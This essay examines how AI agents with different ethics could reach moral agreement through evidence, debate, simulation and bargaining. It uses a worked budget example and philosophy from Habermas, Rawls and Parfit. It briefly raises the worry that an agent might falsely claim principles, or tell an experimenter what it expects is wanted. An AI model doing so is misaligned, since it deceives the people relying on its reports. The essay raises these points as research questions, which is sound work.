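# How AI agents with different ethics might reach moral agreement through evidence, discussion, simulation and bargaining

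## The question and a worked case

Agents disagree morally when they hold different views about what is right or good. Two people may disagree about euthanasia, or about how much a rich country owes a poor one. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what such disagreements show, and about whether they would persist if people knew more and reasoned better. AI agents are software systems that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision. Two of them may have to act together despite holding different ethical views. Can they reach shared moral conclusions through reasoning or negotiation?

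The agents can try to reach agreement in roughly four ways: pooling evidence, arguing at length, simulating outcomes or each other, and bargaining. A bargain can give both agents a plan they can live with without changing what either thinks is right. "Agreement" can therefore mean a shared moral view or only a plan both accept, so for each method we need to ask which kind it produces.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a proposal for aligning AI systems and institutions together, raises the possibility that AI agents will replace people in contract negotiations and diplomacy. It suggests that such agents could make commitments to each other based on values, and could judge a deal by whether it is justifiable to each party. The proposal leaves open how to stop an agent from falsely claiming to hold principles.

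It is less clear that current AI agents have ethical views stable enough to disagree with. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) put frontier models into a simulated economy where an agent completes tasks to pay for its own upkeep. They warn that changing how the task is framed, or the role the prompt suggests, can dramatically change a model's behaviour. They studied cooperation, but I see no reason why the same worry wouldn't apply to ethics. For now, an agent with a settled moral standard is partly an idealisation.

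### Why AI agents might do better than people

People tire of an argument, forget what the other side conceded an hour ago, and hate to lose face. AI agents can keep the whole record and exchange messages very quickly for as long as somebody pays for the computing. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics* describes ADEPT, a system that runs a panel of language models with different personas and logs every prompt, rebuttal and vote, so that anyone can replay the debate. Swapping two personas changed the arguments and alliances even when the final policy choice stayed the same, which a tally of votes alone would have hidden. More discussion may not bring full agreement. In debates between GPT-5.4-nano or GPT-4o agents in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a moderator's synthesis ended outright rejection, but full consensus stayed at 0%.

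Copying is a second resource that people lack. Hammond, Chan and colleagues point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that software is easy to duplicate, so one expensive training run can serve millions of instances. An agent could set one copy to defend the opposing view and another to look for flaws in its own. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how good the long-run future might be, says that with advanced AI each person could run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years and starting from a different place. According to the essay, they probably would not all end in the same place. A more immediate problem is that copies share their blind spots. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* makes the general point that redundancy requires diversity. If a thousand instances of one model return the same moral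 verdict, that may be little stronger evidence than one instance returning it.

Agents could also, in theory, read another agent's code before dealing with it, or run that code on many inputs to see what it would do. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) explains that a program that reads source code must work out how the other will behave, while a joint simulation shows the behaviour directly. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) describes an extreme form of code reading, in which agents decide partly by constructing mathematical proofs about each other's source code.

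The theoretical results are mixed. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, prove that if the only obstacle to cooperation is that one agent can't trust the other, being able to simulate the other makes possible a stable outcome that is better for both. They also prove that in some settings simulation leaves both worse off. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that full transparency is often unrealistic and shows that agents can reach the same set of cooperative outcomes without it, seeing only a single number that measures how alike they are.

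Practice lags far behind theory. Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that mutual transparency had yet to find practical applications, and that nobody had studied these simulation methods in real-world strategic agents. The forum post *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* illustrates the difficulty by comparing AIs that coordinate by reading source code to people who coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. The obvious substitute is a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, though Perrault and Wilder treat that as rich but sometimes unreliable evidence about how a model decides.

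The boldest claim is that AIs could merge their utility functions, which assign each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, another forum post, suggests that AIs will coordinate far more easily than people, and gives such merging as an example. The sceptical post replies that AIs may well have no explicit utility functions, in which case the idea is no better than telling people to merge theirs.

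Most of this theoretical work concerns cooperation, and a player who learns to cooperate typically wants the same things as before. *AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation* reports a result by Madmoun and Lahlou in which a simple communication channel raised cooperation among language-model agents in a game from 0% to 96.7%. No agent had to revise a moral view for this to happen. The ideas that speed, copying, simulation, inspection and merging help agents reach moral agreement are therefore still hypotheses. Each needs a test that measures whether agents change their moral views.

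### Three causes of moral disagreement

How much any of these advantages could help depends on why the agents disagree in the first place.

Sometimes agents disagree morally because they hold different factual beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* notes that people may disagree about the death penalty because they hold different beliefs about its effects. Similarly, Forethought points out that two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences for society. In principle, evidence can resolve such disagreements. For machines, it helps to separate factual questions from moral ones from the start. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) does this by modelling moral evaluation as a hypothetical negotiation, in which each affected agent can raise reasons for or against an act,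 and handling factual reasoning separately.

Sometimes one of them has made an error of reasoning. Forethought singles out "transparent" errors, which people recognize once someone points them out. Other errors are harder to correct, such as when self-interest leads people to resist a plausible moral view because it condemns something they want to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds prejudice, lack of imagination and too little systematic reflection as other causes.

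Sometimes the agents have different fundamental moral standards, and would still disagree if they had the same facts and made no errors of reasoning. Philosophers often call disagreement that would survive ideal conditions "radical", and they dispute how much of it exists. In a 1954 study, Richard Brandt found that the Hopi differed from white Americans in basic moral attitudes, and he thought no difference in non-moral belief could explain this. More recently, the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett traced certain kinds of violence in the American South to a "culture of honour" that permits harsh responses to minor insults. The philosophers John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich argue that disagreement over such responses would plausibly persist under ideal conditions. They admit that the case is tentative, since a critic can always reply that the parties have not reflected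 enough.

That reply is hard to assess because there is no agreed list of what counts as an error. Many philosophers think a moral judgment influenced by emotion is distorted, while others think emotion can help people see what matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that until such questions are answered, any confident estimate of how much moral disagreement is radical may be premature. I think this affects AI agents directly, because two of them could agree on every fact and still argue over whether one has reasoned badly or merely cares about different things.

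### Realism and antirealism

Moral realists and antirealists disagree about whether a fundamental moral disagreement has a right answer. Realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants, and antirealism denies this. For a realist, a dispute over eating meat is like a dispute over the age of the Earth, in that the parties contradict each other and cannot both be right. Some antirealists take a moral conviction to be an attitude, something like a desire, so that people disagree when the world cannot satisfy all their desires together. Others, called relativists, hold that the truth of a moral claim varies with the standards of a person or a group. For readers who find the idea of realism confused, Forethought suggests predicting instead whether humans, aliens and AIs with very different starting points would arrive at the same ethical views under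 the right conditions, or whether only those who started close together would. This question is useful because it is about something that could happen, but it is not quite the same as the original one, since agents might all converge on a mistake, or some might never accept a moral truth that exists.

An AI developer has to decide what values to give its models before anyone has settled whether a universal ethics exists. Anthropic leaves that question open in the document that describes the character it wants its Claude models to have. If there is a "true, universal ethics", the company hopes that Claude will follow it. If there is none, but humanity's moral traditions would grow towards a privileged "basin of consensus", Claude should be good according to that consensus. If there is neither, Claude should be good according to Anthropic's own ideals of honesty, harmlessness and care for everyone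 affected, as further reflection would refine them.

### Two projects and two agents

An invented case makes the three causes easier to tell apart. A budget of 100 units must go to project P or project Q. Each unit spent on P gives people who are well off 3 units of welfare. Each unit spent on Q gives people who are badly off 4 units of welfare if Q's method works, and 1 unit if it does not. Let p be the probability that it works.

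Agent A counts all welfare equally, as a classical utilitarian would. Agent B counts the welfare of the badly off double. This makes it a crude prioritarian, since prioritarians think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Each agent wants the highest expected total by its own count, with each possible result weighted by its probability.

The expected welfare from one unit spent on Q is 4 × p + 1 × (1 − p), or 1 + 3p. One unit spent on P yields 3 for certain.

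For A, Q is better when 1 + 3p > 3. Subtract 1 and divide by 3, and the condition becomes p > 2/3.

For B, the welfare from Q counts twice, so Q is better when 2 × (1 + 3p) > 3. That gives 2 + 6p > 3, so p > 1/6.

With the whole budget in one project, three values of p give these scores:

| Probability that Q works | P, by either count | Q, by A's count | Q, by B's count | A prefers | B prefers |
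|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 300 | 130 | 260 | P | P |
| 0.5 | 300 | 250 | 500 | P | Q |
| 0.8 | 300 | 340 | 680 | Q | Q |

In the middle row, A and B accept the same probability and the same yields, and neither has made an arithmetic error. They still want different projects, and only the weight each gives to the badly off can explain why. New evidence can change how much is at stake for each of them without ending the dispute. If p rises from 0.3 to 0.6, A's preference for P shrinks from a margin of 110 to 20, while B's preference for Q grows from 80 to 260. They will keep choosing differently as long as p stays between 1/6 and 2/3.

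Both choose P when p is below 1/6 and Q when it is above 2/3. A trial that settled for certain whether Q works would therefore end their disagreement over this budget. Their standards would still differ just as much, and a small change to the case can make them disagree again. If p stays at 0.8 but P yields 3.5 instead of 3, A scores P at 350 and Q at 340 and switches to P, while B stays with Q.

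The other two causes can produce the same split vote. Suppose two agents both count welfare equally, but one puts p at 0.8 and the other at 0.5. The first wants Q and the second wants P, and they disagree only about a fact. Or suppose an agent with A's standard puts p at 0.5 but compares Q's 4 with P's 3, forgetting that Q might fail. It picks Q by mistake and should change its mind when somebody points out the error.

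So a single vote is very weak evidence of what caused it. Perrault and Wilder face the same problem in studying cooperation, where different mechanisms can produce similar behaviour, and they recommend varying incentives and information until the rival explanations make different predictions. In the budget case, that would mean giving an agent different values of p and noting where it switches from P to Q. If w is the weight it gives to the badly off, it switches at p = 1/w − 1/3, which is 2/3 for a weight of 1 and 1/6 for a weight of 2. An agent that merged A and B by averaging their weights would have w = 1.5 and would switch at 1/3, where neither A nor B would. The procedure assumes that the agent accepts the stated probability and applies one weight throughout. That assumption needs checking, because framing easily changes current models' choices.

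The case is much simpler than most moral disputes. It puts all welfare on one scale and reduces the difference between two moral outlooks to one number. Returns also never diminish, so each agent wants the whole budget to go to one project, except exactly at its threshold.

Real experiments have had a similar form. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), two language-model agents negotiate an allocation over several rounds, and each proposal pairs a table of numbers with a written justification. But only one agent works from an ethical framework; the other is an unconditioned baseline or a deliberately biased agent. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) gives both agents values that conflict, using 25 pairs of personas whose instructions include spending as little as possible and holding to proven methods. A judge model checks whether both agents explicitly consent to a single actionable plan.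 Such a judge would record an agreement between A and B at p = 0.8, where both want Q, and also at p = 0.5 if they settled on splitting the money equally, which each ranks below its first choice.

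## Agreement, compromise and conformity

Four different outcomes could lie behind a recorded agreement between A and B.

Two agents *agree in principle* when they accept the same moral standard and so give the same verdicts for the same reasons. For example, B might come to think it had no good reason to count the badly off double, and so lower its weight to 1. Both agents would then switch from P to Q at p = 2/3. They would also share a standard if both came to accept a weight of 1.5.

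In *agreement on action*, the agents favour the same act for different moral reasons. At p = 0.8, A wants Q because it expects 340 units of welfare instead of 300. B wants Q partly because of who gets the welfare. B would still want Q if the expected yield fell to 200 units, because it counts those as 400.

A *compromise* is an arrangement that both agents accept without changing their moral views, although at least one of them ranks it below another option. At p = 0.5, A wants P and B wants Q. They might split the budget evenly, which is the second choice of both, without either changing its weight. A scores the split at 275, compared with 300 for P and 250 for Q. B scores it at 400, compared with 500 for Q and 300 for P.

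*Conformity* occurs when an agent changes its stated view because others disagree with it, without gaining a reason that bears on the question. Suppose p is 0.5, nine other agents announce that they favour Q, and A switches its vote to Q. If A suspects that the nine have seen trial results it has not, their votes are evidence about p. If A knows that they have the same data but weight the badly off double, it learns nothing about p from their votes, and switching to avoid standing alone would be conformity. The votes might still be evidence about the right weight, depending on how independently the nine agents arrived at their weights.

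Conformity describes how an agent came to its view, while the other three outcomes describe the views agents hold now. An agent can therefore fit both conformity and one of the other outcomes, which makes some of the cases below awkward to classify.

### Agreement for the same reasons

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas built a theory of morality and democracy around a demanding form of agreement in principle. He writes that parties can accept a negotiated compromise for different reasons, but a consensus reached by argument "must rest on identical reasons able to convince the parties in the same way" (quoted in Jezierska, 2019, *With Habermas against Habermas. Deliberation without Consensus*).

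Such a consensus must come from the right kind of discussion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, Habermas reserves the word "discourse" for speech in which people give reasons to convince everyone present of a disputed claim. Anyone able to speak and act may join, question or introduce any assertion, and express attitudes, desires and needs. No internal or external coercion may stop them from doing so. Participants must assert only what they believe, and must justify a claim when asked or explain why they will not.

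Two principles connect this kind of discussion to morality. By the discourse principle, (D), a norm can claim to be valid only if everyone approves of it, or could, as a participant in a practical discourse. The principle of universalization, (U), concerns the foreseeable consequences and side effects for each person's interests if everybody followed the norm. The norm is valid only if all those affected can accept these effects and prefer them to those of the known alternatives. Habermas later strengthened (U) by making free and joint acceptance by everyone concerned sufficient for validity as well as necessary, and he added people's values to their interests.

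Habermas at first hoped to derive his universalization principle (U) from the rules of discourse together with a weak idea of what it means to justify a norm. If that had worked, any agent willing to argue about ethics would already have been committed to (U), which would have given two agents with different ethics a shared starting point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of his critics accepts the derivation, and perhaps only one of his followers does. Habermas gradually backed away from it and came to present (U) as a hypothesis to be judged by how well it explains the moral point of view. An agent can therefore join the argument and reject (U) without contradicting itself.

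In the budget example, (U) also requires more than agreement between A and B. Suppose A persuades B to count all welfare equally. They now agree in principle, and at p = 0.5 they give everything to P. Their rule of funding whichever project has the higher expected total would still fail (U) if the badly off, who get nothing, could not accept its effects on them.

The two agents could try to settle that by imagining how the badly off would respond, but Habermas (1998) criticises Kant for assuming that people can put themselves in everyone else's situation through imagination alone. He wants everyone to test a norm from their own perspective by actually discussing it with the others. Critics answer that no real discussion can include everyone a norm affects, since some of them are not yet born, so Habermas has to let participants stand in for absent people. The more they do so, the closer his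 procedure comes to Kant's.

### Agreement for different reasons

John Rawls, the American political philosopher, thought that reasonable people in a free society would continue to hold different religious, philosophical and moral outlooks. He hoped they could still reach an *overlapping consensus*, in which they endorse the same principles of justice for their common institutions, each for their own moral reasons. For example, a Christian may support freedom of conscience because forced faith is worthless, and a utilitarian may support it because persecution causes misery.

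Rawls contrasted this with a mere *modus vivendi*. As Zanetti (2011) summarizes his view in *Justice, Peace and Compromise*, the parties to such an arrangement keep to its terms only out of self-interest and will abandon them as soon as they think they can do better. Rawls's example was sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants. Both held that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion, so either side would have stopped tolerating the other once it had the upper hand.

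An overlapping consensus is hard to classify because the citizens agree in principle on a standard for judging their institutions but disagree about why it is right. A and B could reach something similar on a small scale. Both might accept a rule against exaggerating Q's chances in order to get it funded, A because bad forecasts waste welfare and B because the badly off suffer most when a project fails. They could also apply that rule to next year's projects without settling how much the badly off should count.

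Zanetti suspects that much of what Rawls hoped for would really be compromise. She argues that people in a divided society may share the aim of living in peace, but will have to compromise on both how to make decisions and what to decide.

Some agreements don't include a shared principle. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree on a result, and perhaps a modest reason for it, without settling the deeper theory. They can agree to protect an endangered species even if some think nature has value in itself and others are thinking of future medicines. Sunstein also describes the reverse, where people agree on an abstraction such as equality but disagree about what it requires. A and B could both sign a statement that the badly off deserve special concern without changing their weights, since A could take it to mean only that money usually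 does more good among poor people.

### When sharing evidence ends an agreement

If two agents support the same act for different reasons, new evidence can lead them to disagree about it. Suppose A thinks Q works with probability 0.8, and B thinks the probability is 0.2. Both value one unit spent on P at 3. A values a unit spent on Q at 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4, and B values it at 2 × (1 + 3 × 0.2) = 3.2, so both choose Q.

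Then they share what they know and both settle on 0.5. A now values Q at 2.5 and switches to P, while B values it at 5 and stays with Q. Sharing evidence resolved their only factual disagreement, but they no longer agree about what to do.

The agents need not weight their estimates equally. If they give A's estimate a share s of the weight and B's the rest, the pooled probability is 0.2 + 0.6s. B chooses Q at any weighting, because even its own estimate of 0.2 is above its threshold of 1/6. A stays with Q only if the pooled probability exceeds 2/3, so the agreement lasts only if A's estimate gets more than 7/9 (about 78%) of the weight.

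Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls unanimity "spurious" when people share a preference but not their reasons for it. He criticises the principle that if every member of a society prefers one option to another, an impartial observer should prefer it too. He imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. One group expects the bridge to bring a flood of goods and people that will sweep away a backward way of life. The other thinks the country is too small to interest the neighbour's businessmen, and expects a little more convenience with no threat to traditions it loves. Mongin argues that an international organisation should not treat this unanimity as a reason to fund the bridge, because it has only the people's preferences and reasons to go on, and the reasons conflict. He does not conclude that it should refuse. An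 obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

In the formal version, one act produces outcome c if some event happens and outcome d if it does not, and a second act does the reverse. If one person gives the event a probability of 0.8 and prefers c, and the other gives it 0.2 and prefers d, both choose the first act, since each thinks it has an 80% chance of producing the outcome they want. Their disagreements about facts and values cancel out. In the standard theory of rational choice that Mongin uses, any two people whose probabilities differ and who rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders would be spuriously unanimous on infinitely many choices.

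A and B differ less than that, since both rank Q working above P, and P above Q failing. Even when both assign a probability of 0.5 to Q working, they vote differently because they disagree about how much better one outcome is than the next.

Agents still have good reason to share their evidence. If 0.5 is the better estimate, A had been voting for the wrong project by its own standard and should welcome the correction. But someone who only wants Q funded has an incentive to stop A and B from talking.

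### Moral reasons to compromise

Once A and B know that they disagree, they may look for a compromise. In Zanetti's account, this means accepting something that neither thinks best, and that each supports only as long as the other keeps demanding something else. She would not call it a compromise if only one side gave way, though many people would.

Some compromises are easy. If one party wants an opera house and the other a sports stadium, the town can build a small theatre and a football pitch. The philosopher Martin Benjamin called this splitting the difference, and Zanetti considers it a problem of distribution with little moral interest. An even split between P and Q looks much the same. Her example of a harder compromise is German abortion law, which treats an abortion in the first three months as illegal but exempts it from punishment if the woman has gone to counselling. Liberals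 have to accept the time limit and the counselling, while conservatives have to give up a categorical ban on something they consider a matter of life and death. Critics call the law inconsistent because it declares a practice illicit while allowing it.

In compromises like this, as Zanetti describes them, each side does what it considers wrong because doing the wrong thing is right in that situation. This is an odd position, and it raises the question of whether there can be a moral reason to act this way.

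An agent's own moral standard can give it a reason to compromise. Suppose that A and B lose the whole budget if they fail to agree by Friday. By A's count the split scores 275 and deadlock scores nothing, so A's standard favours the split. The philosopher Simon May, the best-known sceptic about principled compromise, accepts reasons of this sort but denies that disagreement itself provides a further one. He argues that if B's arguments show A that its standard may be mistaken, A should correct its view, which isn't compromise; otherwise, A has only practical reasons to give way. Now suppose that A can fund P alone without losing anything or damaging anyone's goodwill. May's argument implies that A then has no moral reason to split the money.

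Benjamin argues that people can compromise without losing their integrity when the facts are uncertain, the question is morally complex, a decision cannot wait and the parties have to go on living together. A person's values usually include peace and respect for others as well as the position in dispute. Other philosophers add that compromise treats fellow citizens as people with an equal right to rule.

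Whether those further reasons apply depends on what an agent values. A and B count only welfare, so the other's dissent matters to each of them only through its effects. An agent that also valued fairness towards those who disagree with it would have another reason to split, but might then stop seeing the split as second best. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs similarly says that if two people each want a whole cake but both think that halves are fair, they have reached a consensus. One critic replies that both still want the whole cake. Zanetti answers a similar worry by saying that the parties share a minimal conviction, such as that peace matters more than getting their way, while each keeps its view of the issue and regrets the result. This seems right for A and B. A can judge that splitting is the best thing to do given B's opposition and still judge that P is the best use of the money.

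Morality can support only some compromises. Zanetti rules out coercion, so a slave who works an extra day to avoid another beating has not compromised. The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit holds that people should never agree to establish or maintain a regime of cruelty and humiliation, even for peace. He calls such agreements rotten compromises.

Zanetti also excludes deals that the parties make for purely strategic reasons. A referee objected that the threat of conflict is often why people compromise at all. Zanetti concedes this and relies on the parties' motives to draw the distinction, though she admits that nobody can establish those motives by observation.

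### Four tests

Motives do leave some traces, especially when an experimenter can run the same agents again under different conditions. An apparent agreement can be checked by seeing whether it holds in private, survives a change in bargaining power, carries over to new cases, and stays the same whoever speaks first. The four outcomes should, on the whole, behave like this:

| Outcome | In private | After a change in bargaining power | In new cases | With a different first speaker |
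|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement in principle | Holds | Holds | Holds | Usually holds |
| Agreement on action | Holds | Holds | Holds only where both standards favour the same act | Holds |
| Compromise | Each agent may prefer something else | Often breaks | Needs a new deal | May change |
| Conformity | Often breaks | Breaks if the pressure came from power | Depends on what others say | Often changes |

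Asking an agent in private, away from the other party's demands, should reveal its own view, because support for a compromise depends on those demands and conformity often depends on an audience. If A has just agreed to a split, and an experimenter then asks it separately how it would spend 100 units at p = 0.5, A will say P, provided the answer has no consequences.

It is hard to test whether a language model was persuaded or merely conformed. Starting a fresh session removes the other agent, but it also removes the arguments, so a model that had good reason to change its mind may return to its old view because it no longer has access to that reason. A better test keeps the arguments but removes who made them and how many agents agreed. Even then, the model may give the answer it predicts the experimenter wants.

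One test of an agreement is whether it survives a change in bargaining power. Rawls used this test to distinguish an overlapping consensus from a modus vivendi. In the budget case, the experimenter gives A sole control of the money after the two agents have agreed to split it. If A immediately moves everything to P, A was keeping to the split only because B had a veto.

But A might keep to the split because it gave its word, while still thinking P is the better project. So an agreement that passes this test is more than a truce of convenience, but it may still be a compromise.

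Two agents with the same standard should still agree in new cases, where p is different. A and B agree when p is 0.8 but disagree when it is 0.4.

Testing whether two agents share a standard requires cases where rival standards give different verdicts. A tester who tried ten values of p between 0.7 and 0.95 would find that A and B agreed every time, and might wrongly conclude that they shared a standard. A tester might also wrongly conclude that two agents have different standards when they disagree only because of an error or a difference in information.

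Changing which agent speaks first does not change the facts or the available arguments. If the agents agree on one conclusion when agent A speaks first and a different one when agent B does, something other than the facts and arguments determined the outcome.

A good bargain can fail this test, since an opening offer often affects the terms. Agreement in principle can also fail it. If the reasons support any weight between 1.3 and 1.6 about equally, A and B might settle on 1.4 in one discussion and 1.5 in another, and sincerely accept the result both times. They would then share a standard, but they could not claim that argument had favored it over the others in that range.

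The hardest case for the tests is an agent that sincerely adopts a principle it first accepted as a concession. Suppose B agreed to a weight of 1.5 only to get a deal, while privately still believing in 2. After a year of using 1.5, B finds that it fits its judgments about particular cases better than 2. It now uses 1.5 in private too, and continues to do so when it gains sole control. At p = 0.25 it chooses P, because Q yields only about 2.6 at the new weight, compared with 3.5 at the old one. Yet if B had opened the negotiation instead of A, the two might have agreed on 1.7.

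If A has also come to believe that 1.5 is the correct weight, then they agree in principle. The view began as a concession, but that doesn't change what B now accepts or why. Rawls thought that religious toleration could develop this way, from a truce people accepted reluctantly into a principle they believed. The result depended on who spoke first, which is a reason to doubt that 1.5 is the correct weight, but not that B believes it is.

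The case is more troubling if B holds 1.5 out of habit and can give no reason for it. B would give the same answers in private, with sole control and in new cases, although its view is only lasting conformity. None of the four tests can distinguish this version of B from the other. An experimenter would have to ask B for its reasons, refute them, and see whether the weight changes.

### Whether cooperation needs agreement in principle

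Agreement on principles may be too high a standard. Two agents that fund the same projects year after year seem to have all the agreement that cooperation requires. Sunstein sees a virtue in setting theories aside, because people can then settle a case without giving up their deepest commitments. Jezierska argues that consensus in Habermas's sense would be undesirable even if people could reach it. When everyone supports the same claims for the same reason, she writes, the result verges on groupthink. She proposes that discussion aim at understanding and that a vote then settle the matter. Habermas leaves room in politics for bargaining and voting, and he later denied that a final consensus, which would make further discussion superfluous, was a meaningful goal.

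The budget case gives this reply some support. A and B disagree only when p lies between 1/6 and 2/3, half of the possible range. If B's weight were 1.1 instead of 2, they would disagree only between about 0.58 and 0.67, or 9% of the range. Standards that are close but not identical can produce agreement on action in nearly all cases, and a bargain could settle the rest.

Agents that share a standard also change their minds together. If A and B both used a weight of 1, a trial that lowered p from 0.8 to 0.5 would move both of them from Q to P. With their actual weights, the same trial makes them disagree. How much this matters depends on how often the facts will change and whether the agents can renegotiate when that happens. Two agents that meet every week to divide a budget can manage with different standards. But if they have to act separately for a year, in situations nobody has foreseen,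 no deal will cover most of what comes up, and each will have to rely on its own view of what is right.

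## When independent lines of moral evidence point the same way

An agent that has to rely on its own view of what is right can check that view against other sources. Suppose agent A counts all welfare equally, but learns that several other agents, two moral theories and most people's judgments about particular cases all favour giving extra weight to the badly off. This could give A a good reason, beyond mere conformity, to change its mind. How far A should change its view depends on how likely the sources were to agree even if they were wrong.

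### Why agreement is evidence

William Whewell, a nineteenth-century English philosopher of science, used the term *consilience of inductions* for cases where a theory that scientists devised for one class of facts turns out to explain a different class too. Newton's theory of gravitation, for example, explained both the orbits of the planets and the slow wobble of the Earth's axis. *Whewell on Inductive Reasoning* quotes him as saying that such success "could not result from anything but the truth of the theory". *Whewell's Consilience of Inductions* notes that later writers use the term for something considerably different. In the loose sense common today, which is the one relevant here, it means any agreement between separate lines of evidence.

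Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if it stays the same across several independent methods of deriving or measuring it. He contrasts this with a chain of reasoning, where every step has to hold. If a moral argument has twenty steps and each is 95% reliable, the whole argument has about a 36% chance of holding. But if three independent arguments support the same conclusion and each has a 30% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 2.7%. Wimsatt warns that the methods may only seem independent, and that good investigators can miss this for a long time.

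We can calculate how strongly agreement between lines of evidence supports a claim. A *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing some evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the claim's prior odds by this ratio gives its new odds. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) shows that we can multiply the ratios for two pieces of evidence if the pieces are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false.

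Suppose A starts with even odds that the badly off deserve extra weight. It consults five independent sources, each right 70% of the time, and all five support the claim. Each source multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, so all five raise them to (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, which is a probability of about 98.6%. If the five sources are copies of one source, the last four add nothing and the probability is 70%.

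Partial agreement is much weaker evidence. If four sources say yes and one says no, the no cancels one yes and the probability is about 93%. If the split is three to two, A's probability is back at 70%, as if it had asked only one source.

The Marquis de Condorcet published the best-known theorem about majority voting between a right and a wrong answer in 1785. He assumed that voters are independent and that each has the same better-than-even chance of being right. The chance that the majority is right then rises toward certainty as the number of voters grows, provided that number is odd. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of five is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 98%.

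The theorem's weak point is its assumption that voters err independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who vote in secret, without influencing each other, can still make correlated errors because they share evidence, concepts or even a noisy room. A later theorem allows for circumstances that mislead most voters at once. If this happens one time in five and circumstances favour the truth otherwise, even an enormous group is right only about 80% of the time.

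If n sources give equally accurate numerical estimates and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average of their estimates is as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. Ten sources at ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent sources. At that correlation, the effective number never exceeds 2, no matter how many sources A adds.

For votes, the formula is only a rough guide and can overstate the evidence. Suppose ten sources are each right 70% of the time. Half the time they all repeat one source's answer, and half the time they answer independently, so each pair has a correlation of 0.5. If all ten say yes, A should put the probability at about 71%, hardly more than if it had asked one source. Ten independent sources would rarely all agree, so unanimity suggests that they were copying.

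### What could count as moral evidence

The sources are less obvious in ethics. One candidate is people's *considered judgments*, which they make about particular cases when they are calm and informed and have nothing to gain. Most people would rather relieve a sick person's pain than give an equal benefit to someone who is already thriving, and B can cite this in support of its weight of 2. Another candidate is an argument from a rival theory. If a theory about fair agreements and a theory about good consequences both support helping the badly off, that seems better evidence than either alone.

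Facts about welfare can also bear on moral questions, often by showing that a judgment is weaker evidence for a moral view than it seemed. Many people think a pound matters more when it goes to a poor person. A can agree without giving extra weight to their welfare, since a pound usually improves it more than it would a richer person's. Only a judgment that equal gains in welfare matter more for the poor would favour B over A, and people may find it hard to separate that judgment from the one about money.

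Learning why someone holds a belief can change how much that belief should count as evidence. If B's developer trained it mainly on appeals from anti-poverty charities, B would probably favour the badly off whether or not the badly off deserve extra weight. A should then treat B's view as weaker evidence that they do.

These kinds of evidence overlap, so it is easy to count the same thing twice. Philosophers usually test a theory against considered judgments and revise it when it fails. A utilitarian who has adjusted a theory until it condemns slavery cannot then cite the theory as further evidence that slavery is wrong.

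All this assumes that the question has a correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the controversial philosophical premise of jury theorems, though it adds that realism is not required. A standard that a society had already constructed would be enough, provided that it did not depend on the vote. But if each agent's own standard determines what is true for it, B's view about the correct weight is no evidence about the correct weight for A.

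### Disagreement between competent judges

If agreement among competent judges supports a moral view, disagreement should count against it. The English utilitarian Henry Sidgwick made this point in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He set four conditions for treating a principle as self-evident: its terms must be clear and precise, it must survive careful reflection, it must be consistent with other principles that seem self-evident, and people must generally agree on it. He argued that because truth is the same for all minds, another person's denial of a claim he affirms tends to "impair my confidence in its validity".

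Sidgwick later wrote that when people disagree, most assume the other person is wrong. He thought a philosopher could assume this only with independent proof that the other person is a worse judge. So A cannot dismiss B just because B rejects equal weighting. A needs another reason, such as B contradicting itself or getting facts wrong.

If A and B are equally reliable and independent, and neither has other evidence, their opposite verdicts cancel out, so each considers a weight of 1 and a weight of 2 equally likely. If both then acted on the average weight of 1.5, they would reach a shared working standard through evidence, without bargaining. But philosophers disagree about whether averaging is the right way to act when one is unsure which moral standard is correct.

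It is also hard to show that two agents are equally reliable about ethics. If they disagree about animals, punishment and promises as well as poverty, each may doubt the other's competence, but those doubts rest on further judgments that the other rejects. The philosopher Adam Elga has argued that if we set all these linked disputes aside, too little is left to determine how reliable the other side is.

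### Parfit's single mountain

In *On What Matters* (2011), the British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that three theories usually treated as rivals lead to the same principles. He compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain from different sides.

The first theory, a revised version of Kant's, tells everyone to follow principles that everyone could rationally choose for everyone to accept. The contractualist theory of the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon forbids acts ruled out by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Rule consequentialism tells everyone to follow the principles whose general acceptance would make things go best.

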